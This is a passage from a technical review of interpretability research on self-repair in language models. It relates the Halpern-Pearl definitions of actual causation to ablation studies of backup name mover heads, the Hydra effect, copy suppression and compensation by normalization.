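In the intact run C is 1. If we hold it there and remove A1, Y = 0 + 1 − 1 = 0. A1 is now a cause by itself under the 2015 definition, although the network computes what it did before. Halpern finds the same with a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match could have started. The lightning and the match are each only part of a cause until he adds variables for whether the fire came from the lightning alone, the match alone or both. Then each is a cause by itself. He regards this as an advantage, because anyone who includes those variables evidently cares how the fire came about. Halpern and Pearl likewise defend the dependence on a model, because they think the argument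 should be about whether the model is a good one. This defense is stronger for neural networks than for forest fires, since anyone can check whether C exists and what it computes. Researchers must still decide how finely to divide the network.

Which causes a definition finds also depends on the values each variable may take. In the poisoning case, Dyrkolbotn shows that Jane becomes part of a cause under the 2015 definition if Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose. He sees no reason why what Jane did should depend on Julie's options. In a network, a component's options are its replacement values. With A1 at 0.5 and A2 at 1, zero ablation makes A2 the only cause of Y reaching 1. If the researcher allows only 0.5 as a replacement for A2, changing either component alone leaves Y at 1 and changing both lowers it to 0.5, so the pair is the cause.

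A more serious problem is that two situations can have the same equations and still seem to need different verdicts. Each toy network has the same equations as a story that Halpern discusses. In one story, an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee, a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway, and the victim survives. The victim lives if there is no poison or there is an antidote, which is an OR gate with both inputs at 1. *What caused what?* (Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues, 2017) also notes that the antidote story is an OR gate with one label switched. The 2005 definition makes the antidote a cause of survival. Most people disagree, though it seems acceptable to call each match a cause when two arsonists each drop one.

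In the other story, the assassin adds poison only because the bodyguard has added the antidote. Let A be the antidote and P the poison:

P = A

Y = A + (1 − P)

If we write B for 1 − P, these become B = 1 − A and Y = A + B, which is the early preemption network. Under every version of the definition, the antidote is a cause, because the victim would die if we took away the antidote and held the poison in place. Yet the antidote only cancelled a danger it had caused. A network component that cancels interference it caused therefore has the same equations as one that keeps a backup silent. The two cases differ in the intact run, where the backup is at 0 and the poison is at 1, but the definition treats 0 and 1 as interchangeable labels.

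One reply is to add variables that describe the mechanism. Another, which Halpern developed with the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, ranks situations by how normal they are and ignores any that are less normal than what happened. A situation where the assassin adds poison without the antidote contradicts the story, so it doesn't count. But a situation where B stays silent with A1 removed contradicts the equations of the preemption network just as much. A ranking that accepts one situation and rejects the other therefore has to come from something other than the equations.

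Ned Hall builds normality into the definition of causation. As Beckers and Vennekens explain, his 2007 account gives each variable a default value, such as a neuron being off. The effect must depend on the cause either in the actual situation or in a "reduction" of it, where every variable has its actual value or its default. If 0 is the default in the preemption network, setting A2 to 0 is a reduction, and Y then depends on A1, so A1 is a cause. Setting A1 to 0 is not a reduction, because it raises B to 1, which is neither B's actual value nor its default, so A2 is not a cause. This works for a ReLU neuron, which can be off. An attention head has no obvious default, and choosing one raises the same difficulty as choosing a replacement value for ablation.

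Finally, finding a cause can take a lot of computation. Checking a proposed set of held components takes one run, but if a network has 100 other components, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sets. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single variable is a cause under the 2015 definition is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case. He presents this as an improvement because the 2005 definition puts the problem in an even harder class.

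### Computing causes for networks

Albantakis and colleagues developed a quantitative account of causation for systems of connected elements with discrete states, such as simple artificial neural networks. It links the elements' states at one step to their states at the next, so causes can be inputs or internal units. Halpern and Pearl look for one condition that reveals a cause, whereas Albantakis and colleagues average over every state the other elements could have been in.

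In an OR gate with unspecified inputs, three of the four input combinations give an output of 1, so the probability of that output is 3/4. Specifying A1 = 1 raises the probability to 1, so A1 has an effect of log₂(1 ÷ 3/4), or about 0.415 bits. A2 has the same effect. But Albantakis and colleagues also require an event to have only one actual cause, which may consist of several elements. A1 and A2 tie, so the cause is one or the other, but which one is undetermined. In an AND gate, the cause is the pair, with a strength of 2 bits.

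The same approach covers threshold units, which are simple model neurons that switch on when enough of their inputs are on. If the threshold is three and four inputs are on, the cause is some set of three, and again nothing determines which. The approach is less suited to preemption, because when it covers several steps at once, it ignores the actual states in between, including whether the backup was silent.

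Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, apply Halpern's 2015 definition to trained networks. They look for causes among the input features, using a separate causal model of how the features affect each other. In their worked example, a bank's network gives a loan applicant a default risk of 0.66, above the cut-off of 0.5. Removing the applicant's negative cashflow doesn't bring the risk below the cut-off, because in the causal model this changes another feature, unsecured exposure, from "no" to "yes". Removing the negative cashflow while holding unsecured exposure at "no" does bring the risk below the cut-off, so negative cashflow is a cause that simple removal would have missed. High expenses are a second cause, and removing them lowers the risk to 0.41 without holding any other feature fixed.

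Each feature can be part of the suspected cause, held fixed, or free to respond, so 28 features give 3²⁸, or about 23 trillion, combinations. To avoid trying them all, Strobel and colleagues calculate upper and lower bounds on the network's output for whole groups of combinations and discard groups that can't change the prediction. With a 180-second limit, their method finished every run with up to 28 features, while brute force failed from 22 onwards. At 34 features, their method also timed out on every run. Among the 115 runs that finished, 68.7% had more than one minimal cause, 13.0% exactly one, and 18.3% none.

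The running time barely changed as the network grew from 96 to 8,160 hidden neurons. It depended far more on the number of candidate causes, which grows when the candidates are internal components. GPT-2 small, for example, has 144 attention heads. The heads' outputs are also continuous, whereas the features in these experiments were all yes-or-no. Strobel and colleagues note that with continuous variables, finding every minimal cause is no longer a finite search, and researchers would first have to specify which changes to allow and what "minimal" means.

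## What happens when working parts of a language model are removed?

The best-known backups in any language model are some of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, came across them while tracing how the model chooses between two names. When they ablated the three heads that seemed to supply the answer, the model still answered correctly.

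### Choosing between Mary and John

Wang and colleagues tested the model on unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". They call the task indirect object identification, because Mary is the indirect object of "gave". A model can solve it by finding the names, dropping the one that appears twice, and outputting the other. They scored each run by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. This difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

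Their circuit for the task has 26 heads of seven types:

| Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token | At the word after the first "John", record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token and induction | At the second "John", signal that the name has appeared before, and where |
| S-inhibition | At "to", use that signal to turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | At "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
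| Negative name mover | At "to", attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | Raise the logit of "Mary" when the name movers are missing |

To find the heads that act directly on the answer, Wang and colleagues wrote contrasting sentences with three unrelated names. They noised one head at a time while holding all the others at their intact values. Noising any of three heads near the end of the network, called the name movers, sharply lowered the logit difference. Noising either of two others, called the negative name movers, raised it.

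Most types of head in the circuit had several members, so there might have been more name movers to find. To check, Wang and colleagues ablated all three known name movers at once, replacing each output with its average over the contrasting sentences. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated their search with the three heads still ablated and found that other heads now supplied the answer. They named eight of these the backup name movers, using a 2% cut-off that they admit was arbitrary. The negative name movers also opposed "Mary" less than before, and one began to support it, so the backups don't account for the whole recovery.

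In the intact run, four of the eight backups already behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names, and the other two favoured "John". Whether a head counts as a backup depends on the task. Rushing and Nanda (2024) report in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that backup name movers sometimes move names on more general text.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the same heads again. On their sentences, ablating the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 by 0.28, or about 11%. Ablating the eight backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of all eleven heads' separate effects. Testing the heads one at a time and adding up the results would therefore capture only about half of what the group contributes.

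### A test for missing parts

Researchers usually check a circuit by ablating everything outside it and measuring how well the circuit still performs, which Wang and colleagues call its faithfulness. Their 26-head circuit came within 0.46 of the full model's logit difference of 3.56. A smaller circuit, with no backups and no negative name movers, came within 0.1. Testing faithfulness therefore doesn't reveal whether a circuit is missing its backups.

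After finding the backups, Wang and colleagues defined a stricter criterion, completeness. Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, and K any set of heads in the circuit. F is the average logit difference, with everything outside the named set ablated:

Incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

If the circuit leaves nothing out, removing a set of components K should do the same damage to the circuit as to the full model. Suppose that a model computes an answer through two identical chains joined by an OR gate, and a researcher's circuit contains only one of them. The circuit is perfectly faithful, but if K is that whole chain, removing it leaves nothing of the circuit, while the model still answers through the other chain. The score, which measures the difference between the two results, is then large. When K is the three name mover heads, the test repeats the check that had exposed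 the backup heads.

The number of possible sets K doubles with each head in the circuit, so Wang and colleagues could only sample them. Random sets gave small scores, and so did sets made up of every head of one type. But when they built up K one head at a time, choosing heads to make the score as large as possible, the score reached 3.09, or 87% of the intact logit difference. Even with the eight backups included, the circuit was still missing something that the model could use. The sets found this way mixed heads of several types, and Wang and colleagues could not say what most of them had in common.

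### The Hydra effect

That evidence came from one narrow task in a small model. McGrath and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured how each layer affected the logit of the model's top answer.

Ablating a layer removes its own contribution and can also damage later layers that rely on it. They therefore expected a layer's total effect to be at least as large as its direct effect. For most layers and prompts it was smaller, and the correlation between the two was low. To find out why, they proceeded in three steps:

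1. Run the prompt intact and record every layer's direct effect.
2. Ablate one layer and run the prompt again.
3. Compare the direct effects of the later layers in the two runs.

In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then contributed much more to the answer than in the intact run. The contributions of the other attention layers hardly changed. Many of the MLP layers, which had been lowering the answer's logit, now lowered it less. McGrath and colleagues called the later attention layer's increased contribution the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout caused the backups in GPT-2 small, but DeepMind had trained this model without dropout.

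To measure the size of the response, they added up the changes in the later layers' direct effects:

Compensation = sum over later layers of (direct effect after ablation − direct effect before)

They then fitted a straight line, across all the prompts, between the ablated layer's direct effect and this compensation. When a middle layer was ablated, later layers restored about 70% of its lost contribution. At that rate, ablating a layer that contributes 2 logits lowers the output by about 0.6 logits. The line fit best at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance. The variance explained measures how predictably the later layers compensated, not how much they restored. If they restored exactly 10% of every loss, it would be 100%.

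The compensation was incomplete at every layer past the 13th, and it had little relation to the direct effect in the earliest and last layers. Early layers have almost no direct effect because they work through later ones, and the last layers have few layers after them that can respond. At layer 23, nearly all the response came from MLP layers whose opposing effect shrank, so attributing the 92% to backups would be misleading.

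### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda wanted to know whether self-repair was peculiar to narrow tasks, or to ablations as drastic as removing a whole layer. They ablated one head at a time on ordinary text from the Pile, a large collection of documents. They ran a million tokens through each of several Pythia models (open models trained on the Pile) and through the small and medium versions of GPT-2, and smaller samples through models such as Llama-7B. They used resample ablation, with values from unrelated text. They defined the effect as the logit of the correct next token, and self-repair as:

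Self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. Ablating the head reduces this direct effect to about zero, a change of −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If it falls by 0.7, self-repair is −0.2, which means the ablation also made later components perform worse. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage.

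Any one head matters on only a few tokens, so self-repair was averaged over the 2% of tokens where the head's direct effect was highest. Many heads in the later layers of these models showed self-repair, including some in the last layer of Pythia-1B. No head or neuron comes after that layer to compensate, so only the final rescaling of the residual stream can respond.

Ablating a head still made predictions worse on average, so the repair was incomplete. It also varied greatly from token to token. For two heads in Pythia-410M that were repaired on average, the repair on single tokens ranged from very little to more than the head had contributed, so that removing the head sometimes improved the prediction. Another head in the same model had large direct effects with no clear relation to what happened when Rushing and Nanda ablated it. Results for single heads were no tidier than McGrath's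 for whole layers, though Rushing and Nanda had thought the untidiness might come from removing so much at once. They reject any rule of the form "late heads are repaired by 70%". McGrath's figure is best read as an average for the middle layers of one model, on one kind of prompt.

Self-repair doesn't seem to occur for every attention head. Rushing and Nanda informally observe that previous token and induction heads don't appear to benefit from it.

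### Smaller repairs in larger models

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) returned to the Mary-and-John task to see whether self-repair changes with model size. They used six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. In each model, they zeroed enough of the heads that retrieve the right name to remove about 0.8 logits of direct contribution, then measured how far the logit difference fell. The last column below gives the part of the removed contribution that didn't show up in that fall.

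| Parameters | Contribution removed | Fall in logit difference | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

The negative falls mean that the three smaller models preferred the right name slightly more after losing heads that had supported it. The three larger ones restored less than half of the loss. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia restored a third, while the middle layers of McGrath's Chinchilla model, which is about the same size, restored 70%. These two figures don't conflict, because Gupta and colleagues removed selected heads on a name task and McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers on factual prompts. They do show that a model's size alone doesn't determine how much it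 repairs.

Larger models can have backups even when their net repair is smaller. When Gupta and colleagues ablated the retrieval heads in the largest model, holding the most responsive backup heads at their intact values increased the fall from 0.58 to 0.88 logits. They suggest that the response in large models may involve many heads whose changes partly cancel, but they haven't tested this. They had only one trained model of each size, so their error estimates cover differences between prompts but not between training runs.

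### What a small effect doesn't show

In the smallest Pythia model, the retrieval heads would have seemed useless, or even slightly harmful, if ablation had been the only test. Gupta and colleagues ablated them again while holding two groups of later heads at their intact values: the backups, and the heads that normally suppress the name about to be output. The logit difference then fell by 0.73, most of the 0.80 that the retrieval heads had contributed.

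Ablating the retrieval heads while holding the two groups fixed is close to the test in Halpern's 2015 definition of a cause. Suppose the effect is that the logit difference stays within half a logit of its value in the intact model. On average, the effect still occurs when only the retrieval heads are ablated, but not when they are ablated with the two groups held fixed. The retrieval heads therefore count as a cause, even though their total effect on the logit difference is about zero.

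The same doubt applies to earlier work on pruning. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, recount that in 2019 Paul Michel and colleagues ablated each of the 144 heads of the model BERT and found that most of them made little difference. Those heads may have been idle, or other heads may have compensated for their loss, and we can't tell which by removing them one at a time. Kadem and Zheng point out that standard criteria for a good explanation assume that removing one component has the same effect whether or not another is present, but with self-repair the effect depends on which other components remain.

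Rushing and Nanda are less worried about circuits in general. To build a circuit, a researcher only has to decide whether each component matters, and a few components usually matter far more than the rest. An important head that loses half its measured effect to self-repair will still stand out. They expect the mistakes to involve borderline components, particularly when some are repaired much more than others. This is reasonable where repair is partial, but it doesn't apply in cases like the three smaller Pythia models, where repair was complete.

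### States that the network never meets

Ablation itself may produce the response. Rushing and Nanda warn that an ablated network may be in a state that no input could produce. Training never prepared it for such states, so its behaviour there may reveal little about how it normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds a clear gap between natural activations and those produced by three popular intervention methods, even where the model's behaviour looks right. None of the three is an ordinary ablation, but the same concern applies to ablation. Such a gap can be harmless, and *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tests ways of detecting harmful gaps against cases where the answer is known.

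Some self-repair seems to be a by-product of normalization. A transformer divides the final residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the division enlarges everything that remains, including the logit of the right token. Rushing and Nanda tested one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where it mattered most. The rescaling enlarged the remaining logits on 100% of those tokens under zero ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 90.66% under resample ablation. For another head in the same model, zero ablation could even raise the correct token's logit when the head had been supporting that token. Rushing and Nanda advise against zero ablation for this reason, though the three types had similar effects on the scale for one head in GPT-2 small. They roughly estimate that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, which leaves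 much of self-repair unexplained.

Self-repair occurs with several types of ablation. Wang and colleagues found it when they replaced a component's output with an average, McGrath and colleagues when they used values from other prompts, and Gupta and colleagues when they used zeros. Gupta and colleagues also tried a milder disturbance, rounding the weights of ten retrieval heads in the smallest Pythia model to 4 bits each, as engineers do to make models cheaper to run. The heads stayed active, but their direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, while the output fell by only 0.54. This shows that self-repair can occur without deleting anything. It doesn't show how much self-repair a well-compressed model would have, because they rounded more crudely than an engineer would.

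Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, addressed the objection more directly by placing every ablation on one scale. They asked four language models whether statements were true, and paired each statement with a false version that differed in one fact. In each model, one or two neurons carried about half of the effect on the verdict. Let m be the midpoint of such a neuron's values on the two statements, Δ its value on the partner statement minus its value on the original, and v the value that a researcher puts in. The dose is:

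λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

The intact value has a dose of 1, the partner's value a dose of −1, and the midpoint a dose of 0. Suppose a neuron is at 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one. Then m is 4 and Δ is −2, so setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −4, far outside the natural range. Mean ablation can also overshoot. If the neuron's average over all statements is 4.5, but its values on one pair are 4.1 and 3.9, the dose is 5.

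Ahmad and colleagues found self-repair at doses between −1 and 1, where it shouldn't occur if it were only a reaction to unnatural values. They followed 81 later components, chosen from the weights alone, and 68 of them changed their contribution to the verdict reliably as the dose changed. The change was nearly linear, and lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each component's range. In 52 of the 68, the contribution rose as the neuron's signal fell, which makes them counterweights. This is strong evidence that the response doesn't depend on extreme values, at least for true-or-false questions. It doesn't remove the objection entirely, because the network would never combine a neuron's value from the false statement with everything else from the true one, even though each value is natural by itself.

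Gong and colleagues tested whether any disturbance of the right size would activate the backup heads in GPT-2 small. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in how much ablating them hurt the task and in how far it shifted the output. With the real name movers ablated, their method for finding backups scored 0.94 at picking out the eight known ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. With the matched sets ablated, it averaged 0.40. The backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers, which would be hard to explain if ablation only disrupted the network in a general way.

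Damaging the input instead of the network offers another comparison, because nobody changes the internal states directly. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small transformers on clean number sequences and found that they could often continue a sequence correctly with some of its numbers missing or replaced. In a 10-layer model, they also ablated four, six or all eight heads of a single layer, and accuracy, averaged over the choice of layer, stayed close to its usual level. Recovery therefore didn't generally rely on one layer's heads, though the average could hide a layer that mattered. Garg and Beck regard recovery from damaged inputs as a different problem from repair after ablation, and their result shows only that transformers can withstand damage they weren't trained to handle.

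Later layers also counteract earlier ones in undamaged models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream on ordinary documents. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added, and it reversed more when the earlier contribution was stronger. A component that behaves this way will reverse less when a researcher ablates the layer before it, which will look like repair. But GPT-2 was one of the two families without the pattern, so this pattern can't explain the backups that Wang and colleagues found there.

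## Do other parts step in, or stop opposing?

Researchers usually report self-repair as one number, but networks that work differently can have the same number. Suppose component A adds 2.0 to the logit of the right answer, but removing A lowers that logit by only 0.5. In one network, this happens because a backup component, B, adds nothing while A is active and 1.5 once A is removed. In another, an opposing component, N, subtracts 1.5 while A is active and nothing once A is removed. If the remaining components add 1.0 in the first network and 2.5 in the second, removing A lowers the logit from 3.0 to 2.5 in both.

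| Run | Network with backup B | Network with opponent N |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 1.0 + 2.0 + 0 = 3.0 | 2.5 + 2.0 − 1.5 = 3.0 |
| Remove A | 1.0 + 0 + 1.5 = 2.5 | 2.5 + 0 + 0 = 2.5 |
| Remove A, hold B or N at its intact value | 1.0 + 0 + 0 = 1.0 | 2.5 + 0 − 1.5 = 1.0 |
| Remove only B or N | 1.0 + 2.0 + 0 = 3.0 | 2.5 + 2.0 + 0 = 4.5 |
| Remove A and B, or A and N | 1.0 + 0 + 0 = 1.0 | 2.5 + 0 + 0 = 2.5 |

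Removing A has a direct effect of −2.0 and a total effect of −0.5 in both networks. Holding the later component at its intact value doesn't separate them either. This kind of test, which Gupta and colleagues ran on the Pythia models, measures how much the later components' response restores, but gives the same result whether they stepped in or stopped opposing. To tell the networks apart, we have to look at what B and N contribute in the intact run, or remove them as well.

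Only the network with the backup contains preemption. The effect here is a logit of at least 2.0. In the backup network, the effect survives if only A is removed but disappears if both A and B are removed. In the network with the opponent, the remaining components reach 2.5 on their own, and N does nothing once A is removed, so N can't have taken over A's work. A mostly cancels opposition that it provoked, like the bodyguard's antidote, which cancels the poison that it prompted. Halpern's 2015 definition counts A as a cause in both networks, because removing A while holding B or N fixed lowers the logit to 1.0.

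McGrath and colleagues describe the same contrast with two small equations. A variable x normally equals the input u, and a later component adds f:

y = x + f(x, u)

Erasure: f = −x

Self-repair: f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise

Setting x to 0 raises f by u in both cases, so y stays at 0 under erasure and at u under self-repair. But the self-repair equation is an all-or-nothing switch. If x fell only to half of u, f would still jump to u, and y would be 1.5u. A backup that supplied exactly what was missing would instead follow f = u − x, which is a straight line with the same slope as erasure, −1, but higher by u. We therefore can't distinguish such a backup from an opponent by how f responds to changes in x, but we can by its value in the intact run, which is 0 for the backup and −u for the opponent.

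### Copy suppression

The best-understood opposing component in a real model is head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small (head 10.7), one of the two negative name movers from the Mary-and-John task. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) worked out what it does on ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" because the word has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

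This behaviour appears in the head's weights as well as in its outputs. In a simplified setting where the stream predicts a single token, the head's strongest match is that same token for 95.7% of the vocabulary. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most. Deleting everything the head does apart from copy suppression preserved 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions. Copy suppression is thus what the head mainly does in normal operation, and it improves the model's predictions on average.

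Self-repair follows from this suppression. When researchers ablate the three name movers, the stream predicts "Mary" less strongly, so head 10.7 has less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues measured each later component's share of the repair by dividing the change in its contribution by the sum of all such changes. The two negative name movers together accounted for 39%. Several other heads, which had no large negative contribution in the intact run, began to support "Mary" after the ablation through a qualitatively different mechanism. So even in a small model, a single ablation can both reduce opposition from some heads and bring in support from others.

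### Erasure in MLP layers

In the Chinchilla model, the mix of responses changed with the depth of the ablated layer. When McGrath and colleagues ablated early attention layers, later attention layers made up much more of the response. By layer 22, the MLP response was the better predictor of how much the network compensated. The MLP layers contributed to this compensation only by opposing the answer less.

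The attention part is harder to classify. An attention layer's contribution is the sum of its heads' contributions, so it rises if a backup head starts contributing or a suppressing head suppresses less. In GPT-2 small, layer 10 contains heads of both types. McGrath and colleagues ablated and measured whole layers, so attention layer 20's contribution could have grown for either reason after they ablated layer 18. The name "Hydra effect" suggests that a new head has taken over, but these measurements can't establish that.

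Rushing and Nanda, who looked inside the MLP layers, give an example in which an early component adds x to a logit and a later one that responds to it adds −0.7x. Removing the early component also removes the later one's −0.7x, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. They call this anti-erasure. It requires a causal link between the two components. If a third component drove both, removing the early one would leave the −0.7x in place.

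To find such neurons, they ablated head 10.11 of Pythia-160M, which comes just before the last MLP layer. On each of the tokens where that MLP layer repaired the most, they examined the neuron whose contribution rose most. This neuron had usually been lowering the correct token's logit, and it did so less after the ablation. The MLP layer as a whole was usually raising that logit, so measuring only the whole layer would have missed the opposition inside it.

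A few neurons often account for a large share of the repair. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the top neuron alone made up for at least a tenth of one ablated head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But which neurons do this varies from prompt to prompt. In the Pythia model, no neuron ranked in the top ten for repair on more than 16% of the tokens. Rushing and Nanda also suspect that some 40% of the layer's neurons change slightly in ways that mostly cancel, so the strongest few don't account for all of the repair.

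### Repair from rescaling and from attention

Some repair needs no component that is specially suited to either role. One example is the final rescaling of the residual stream, which divides it by a scale factor S in the intact run and usually by a smaller factor, S′, after an ablation. For a head in the last layer, Rushing and Nanda derive:

Change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

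Suppose that the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, instead of −0.5. A 2% change in the scale factor has restored 0.19, or 38% of the head's contribution, because it applies to the whole remaining logit. The other components' existing contributions have each been scaled up by 2%, and none of those components has taken over the head's work.

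Rushing and Nanda's rough figure of 30% for rescaling is an average of percentages calculated for each token. They capped each percentage between 0 and 100 before averaging, because small direct effects otherwise gave absurdly large values. They treat the figure as a sign that rescaling matters, not as a precise measurement.

The softmax inside an attention head can also produce repair. A head gives each earlier token a score, and the softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three tokens whose values are 1, 1 and 0 and whose weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The head outputs 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. If we remove the first token's score, the softmax moves its weight to the second token, and the output is still 1. The output falls to 0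 only if we remove both scores.

Small changes to a score have no effect either. Let s be a token's weight and g the amount by which the final logit would rise per unit of that weight. Edin and colleagues show that the logit's sensitivity to the score of token j is:

s_j × the sum over the other tokens k of s_k × (g_j − g_k)

The first two tokens have the same g, so their difference is zero, and the third token has no weight. The sensitivity is therefore zero for both tokens that supply the output. An earlier component that works by raising one of these scores will seem to have no effect, whether researchers remove it or change it slightly. Edin and colleagues found this form of self-repair in all the language models they tested.

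The comparison to a firing squad is right for the example. Each token supplies half of the output in the intact run, and either would be enough alone, so this is overdetermination. But if the weights are 0.98, 0.02 and 0, the second token supplies almost nothing until the first token's score is removed, and then it supplies everything. That is very close to preemption, with the softmax suppressing the backup. The same arithmetic can therefore produce either kind of redundancy, depending on how the head divides its attention.

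### One law for every response?

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair has a single clear explanation. They say that later components already oppose a signal in the intact model, and that ablating that signal removes the opposition. Rushing and Nanda concluded that a single clear explanation was unlikely.

Their evidence comes from the dose scale, on which 1 is the intact value and −1 the partner statement's. They call the one or two neurons that they dose in each model the core. At each dose λ they measured a later component's contribution E, the amount by which the verdict weakens when that component takes its value from the partner statement. They found that:

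E(λ) = own + γ × λ

Here "own" is what the component contributes at a dose of 0, where the core carries no true-or-false signal, and γ is how strongly its contribution follows the core. A counterweight has a negative γ. One neuron in Gemma 2 9B has an own value of −0.20 and a γ of −0.65, so it contributes −0.85 in the intact run, −0.20 at a dose of 0 and +0.45 at a dose of −1. The contribution is positive at −1 because the core now pushes towards the wrong answer and the neuron still pushes against the core, so the positive value doesn't mean that the neuron has taken over the core's function.

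The law describes the 68 components with a reliable response, including the 52 counterweights. The fitted lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance at the half doses, depending on the model. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that a slightly curved line predicted the half doses better than a straight one, as did joining the neighbouring measurements, and that the response levels off beyond −1. The results count against a component that stays off until the core's signal drops below some threshold. However, they are averages over hundreds of statement pairs, and if each pair had its own threshold, the average could still look like a smooth slope.

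This compensation may not all be released opposition. The featured neurons, one per model, do oppose the verdict in the intact run. But a negative γ doesn't guarantee opposition, because the intact contribution is own + γ, which is positive whenever own is larger than the size of γ. In Mistral 7B, a direction in the output of one attention head has an own value of +0.30 and a γ of −0.08. The fit is loose, but it puts the contribution at +0.22 in the intact run and +0.30 once the core's signal is gone, so this component supported the verdict in both cases. A graded backup that contributed nothing in the intact run would also have a negative γ.

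Ahmad and colleagues rightly stress that γ is present before any ablation, but this doesn't favour opponents over backups. Ablation doesn't change a network's weights, so a silent backup's readiness to respond is also present beforehand. Their evidence does show that most of these components read the core. The better a component's input weights line up with what the core writes, the steeper its slope tends to be, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. The same components also respond in the original pretrained models, so instruction tuning didn't create the pattern.

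The evidence for the law is also narrow. The main experiments cover one task, with a verdict at a single position, and Ahmad and colleagues chose the components because their weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false". Components chosen that way could easily be opponents more often than most. Even if the effects shared a straight-line form, they would still come from several mechanisms, since an attention head that stops suppressing a copied word works quite differently from an MLP neuron that stops erasing a prediction.

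Ahmad and colleagues also calculate that renormalisation could explain at most 4.5% of the change in a single neuron's contribution, based on one neuron in each of three models. This figure is not directly comparable to Rushing and Nanda's 30%, which estimated how much of an ablated head's direct effect renormalisation restores in the output. Renormalisation multiplies a contribution by a positive number, so it could not turn these neurons' opposition into support.

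The interventions also differ in how they affect the stream's size. Deleting a head tends to shrink the stream, but swapping in a neuron's value from another statement doesn't necessarily do so, and large doses can make the stream grow. Ahmad and colleagues warn that their ceiling doesn't apply to deletion. Gong and colleagues deleted the name movers in GPT-2 small and repeated their measurements with the scale factors fixed at their values in the intact model. The backup heads kept about 81% of the growth in their effect, so rescaling contributed noticeably to the response but didn't create it.

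### The backup heads, before and after

A test in GPT-2 small bears on both accounts. Ahmad and colleagues tested their law on the Mary-and-John task, using two of the three name movers, heads 9.6 and 9.9, as the core. Ten later heads in the published circuit can respond. Seven of them followed the law, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7, the copy suppressor, had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89. The next steepest was −0.13, for a backup name mover. The seven also included the third name mover, so one of the primary name movers partly backs up the other two.

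Ahmad and colleagues conclude from this that the "backup" Wang and colleagues reported is the release of a coupling that was already active. That fits everything else known about head 10.7, but we can't tell from the slope whether the backup heads began above or below zero.

Gong and colleagues measured that directly. They added up each group's direct contributions to the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one, before and after deleting all three name movers:

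| Heads | Intact | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backup name movers | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.16 |
| Whole model's logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

As a group, the backups supported the right name before the ablation and supported it about three times as strongly afterwards. The other 133 heads, which include both negative name movers, went from opposing the right name to supporting it slightly. Each group supplied about half of the heads' compensation.

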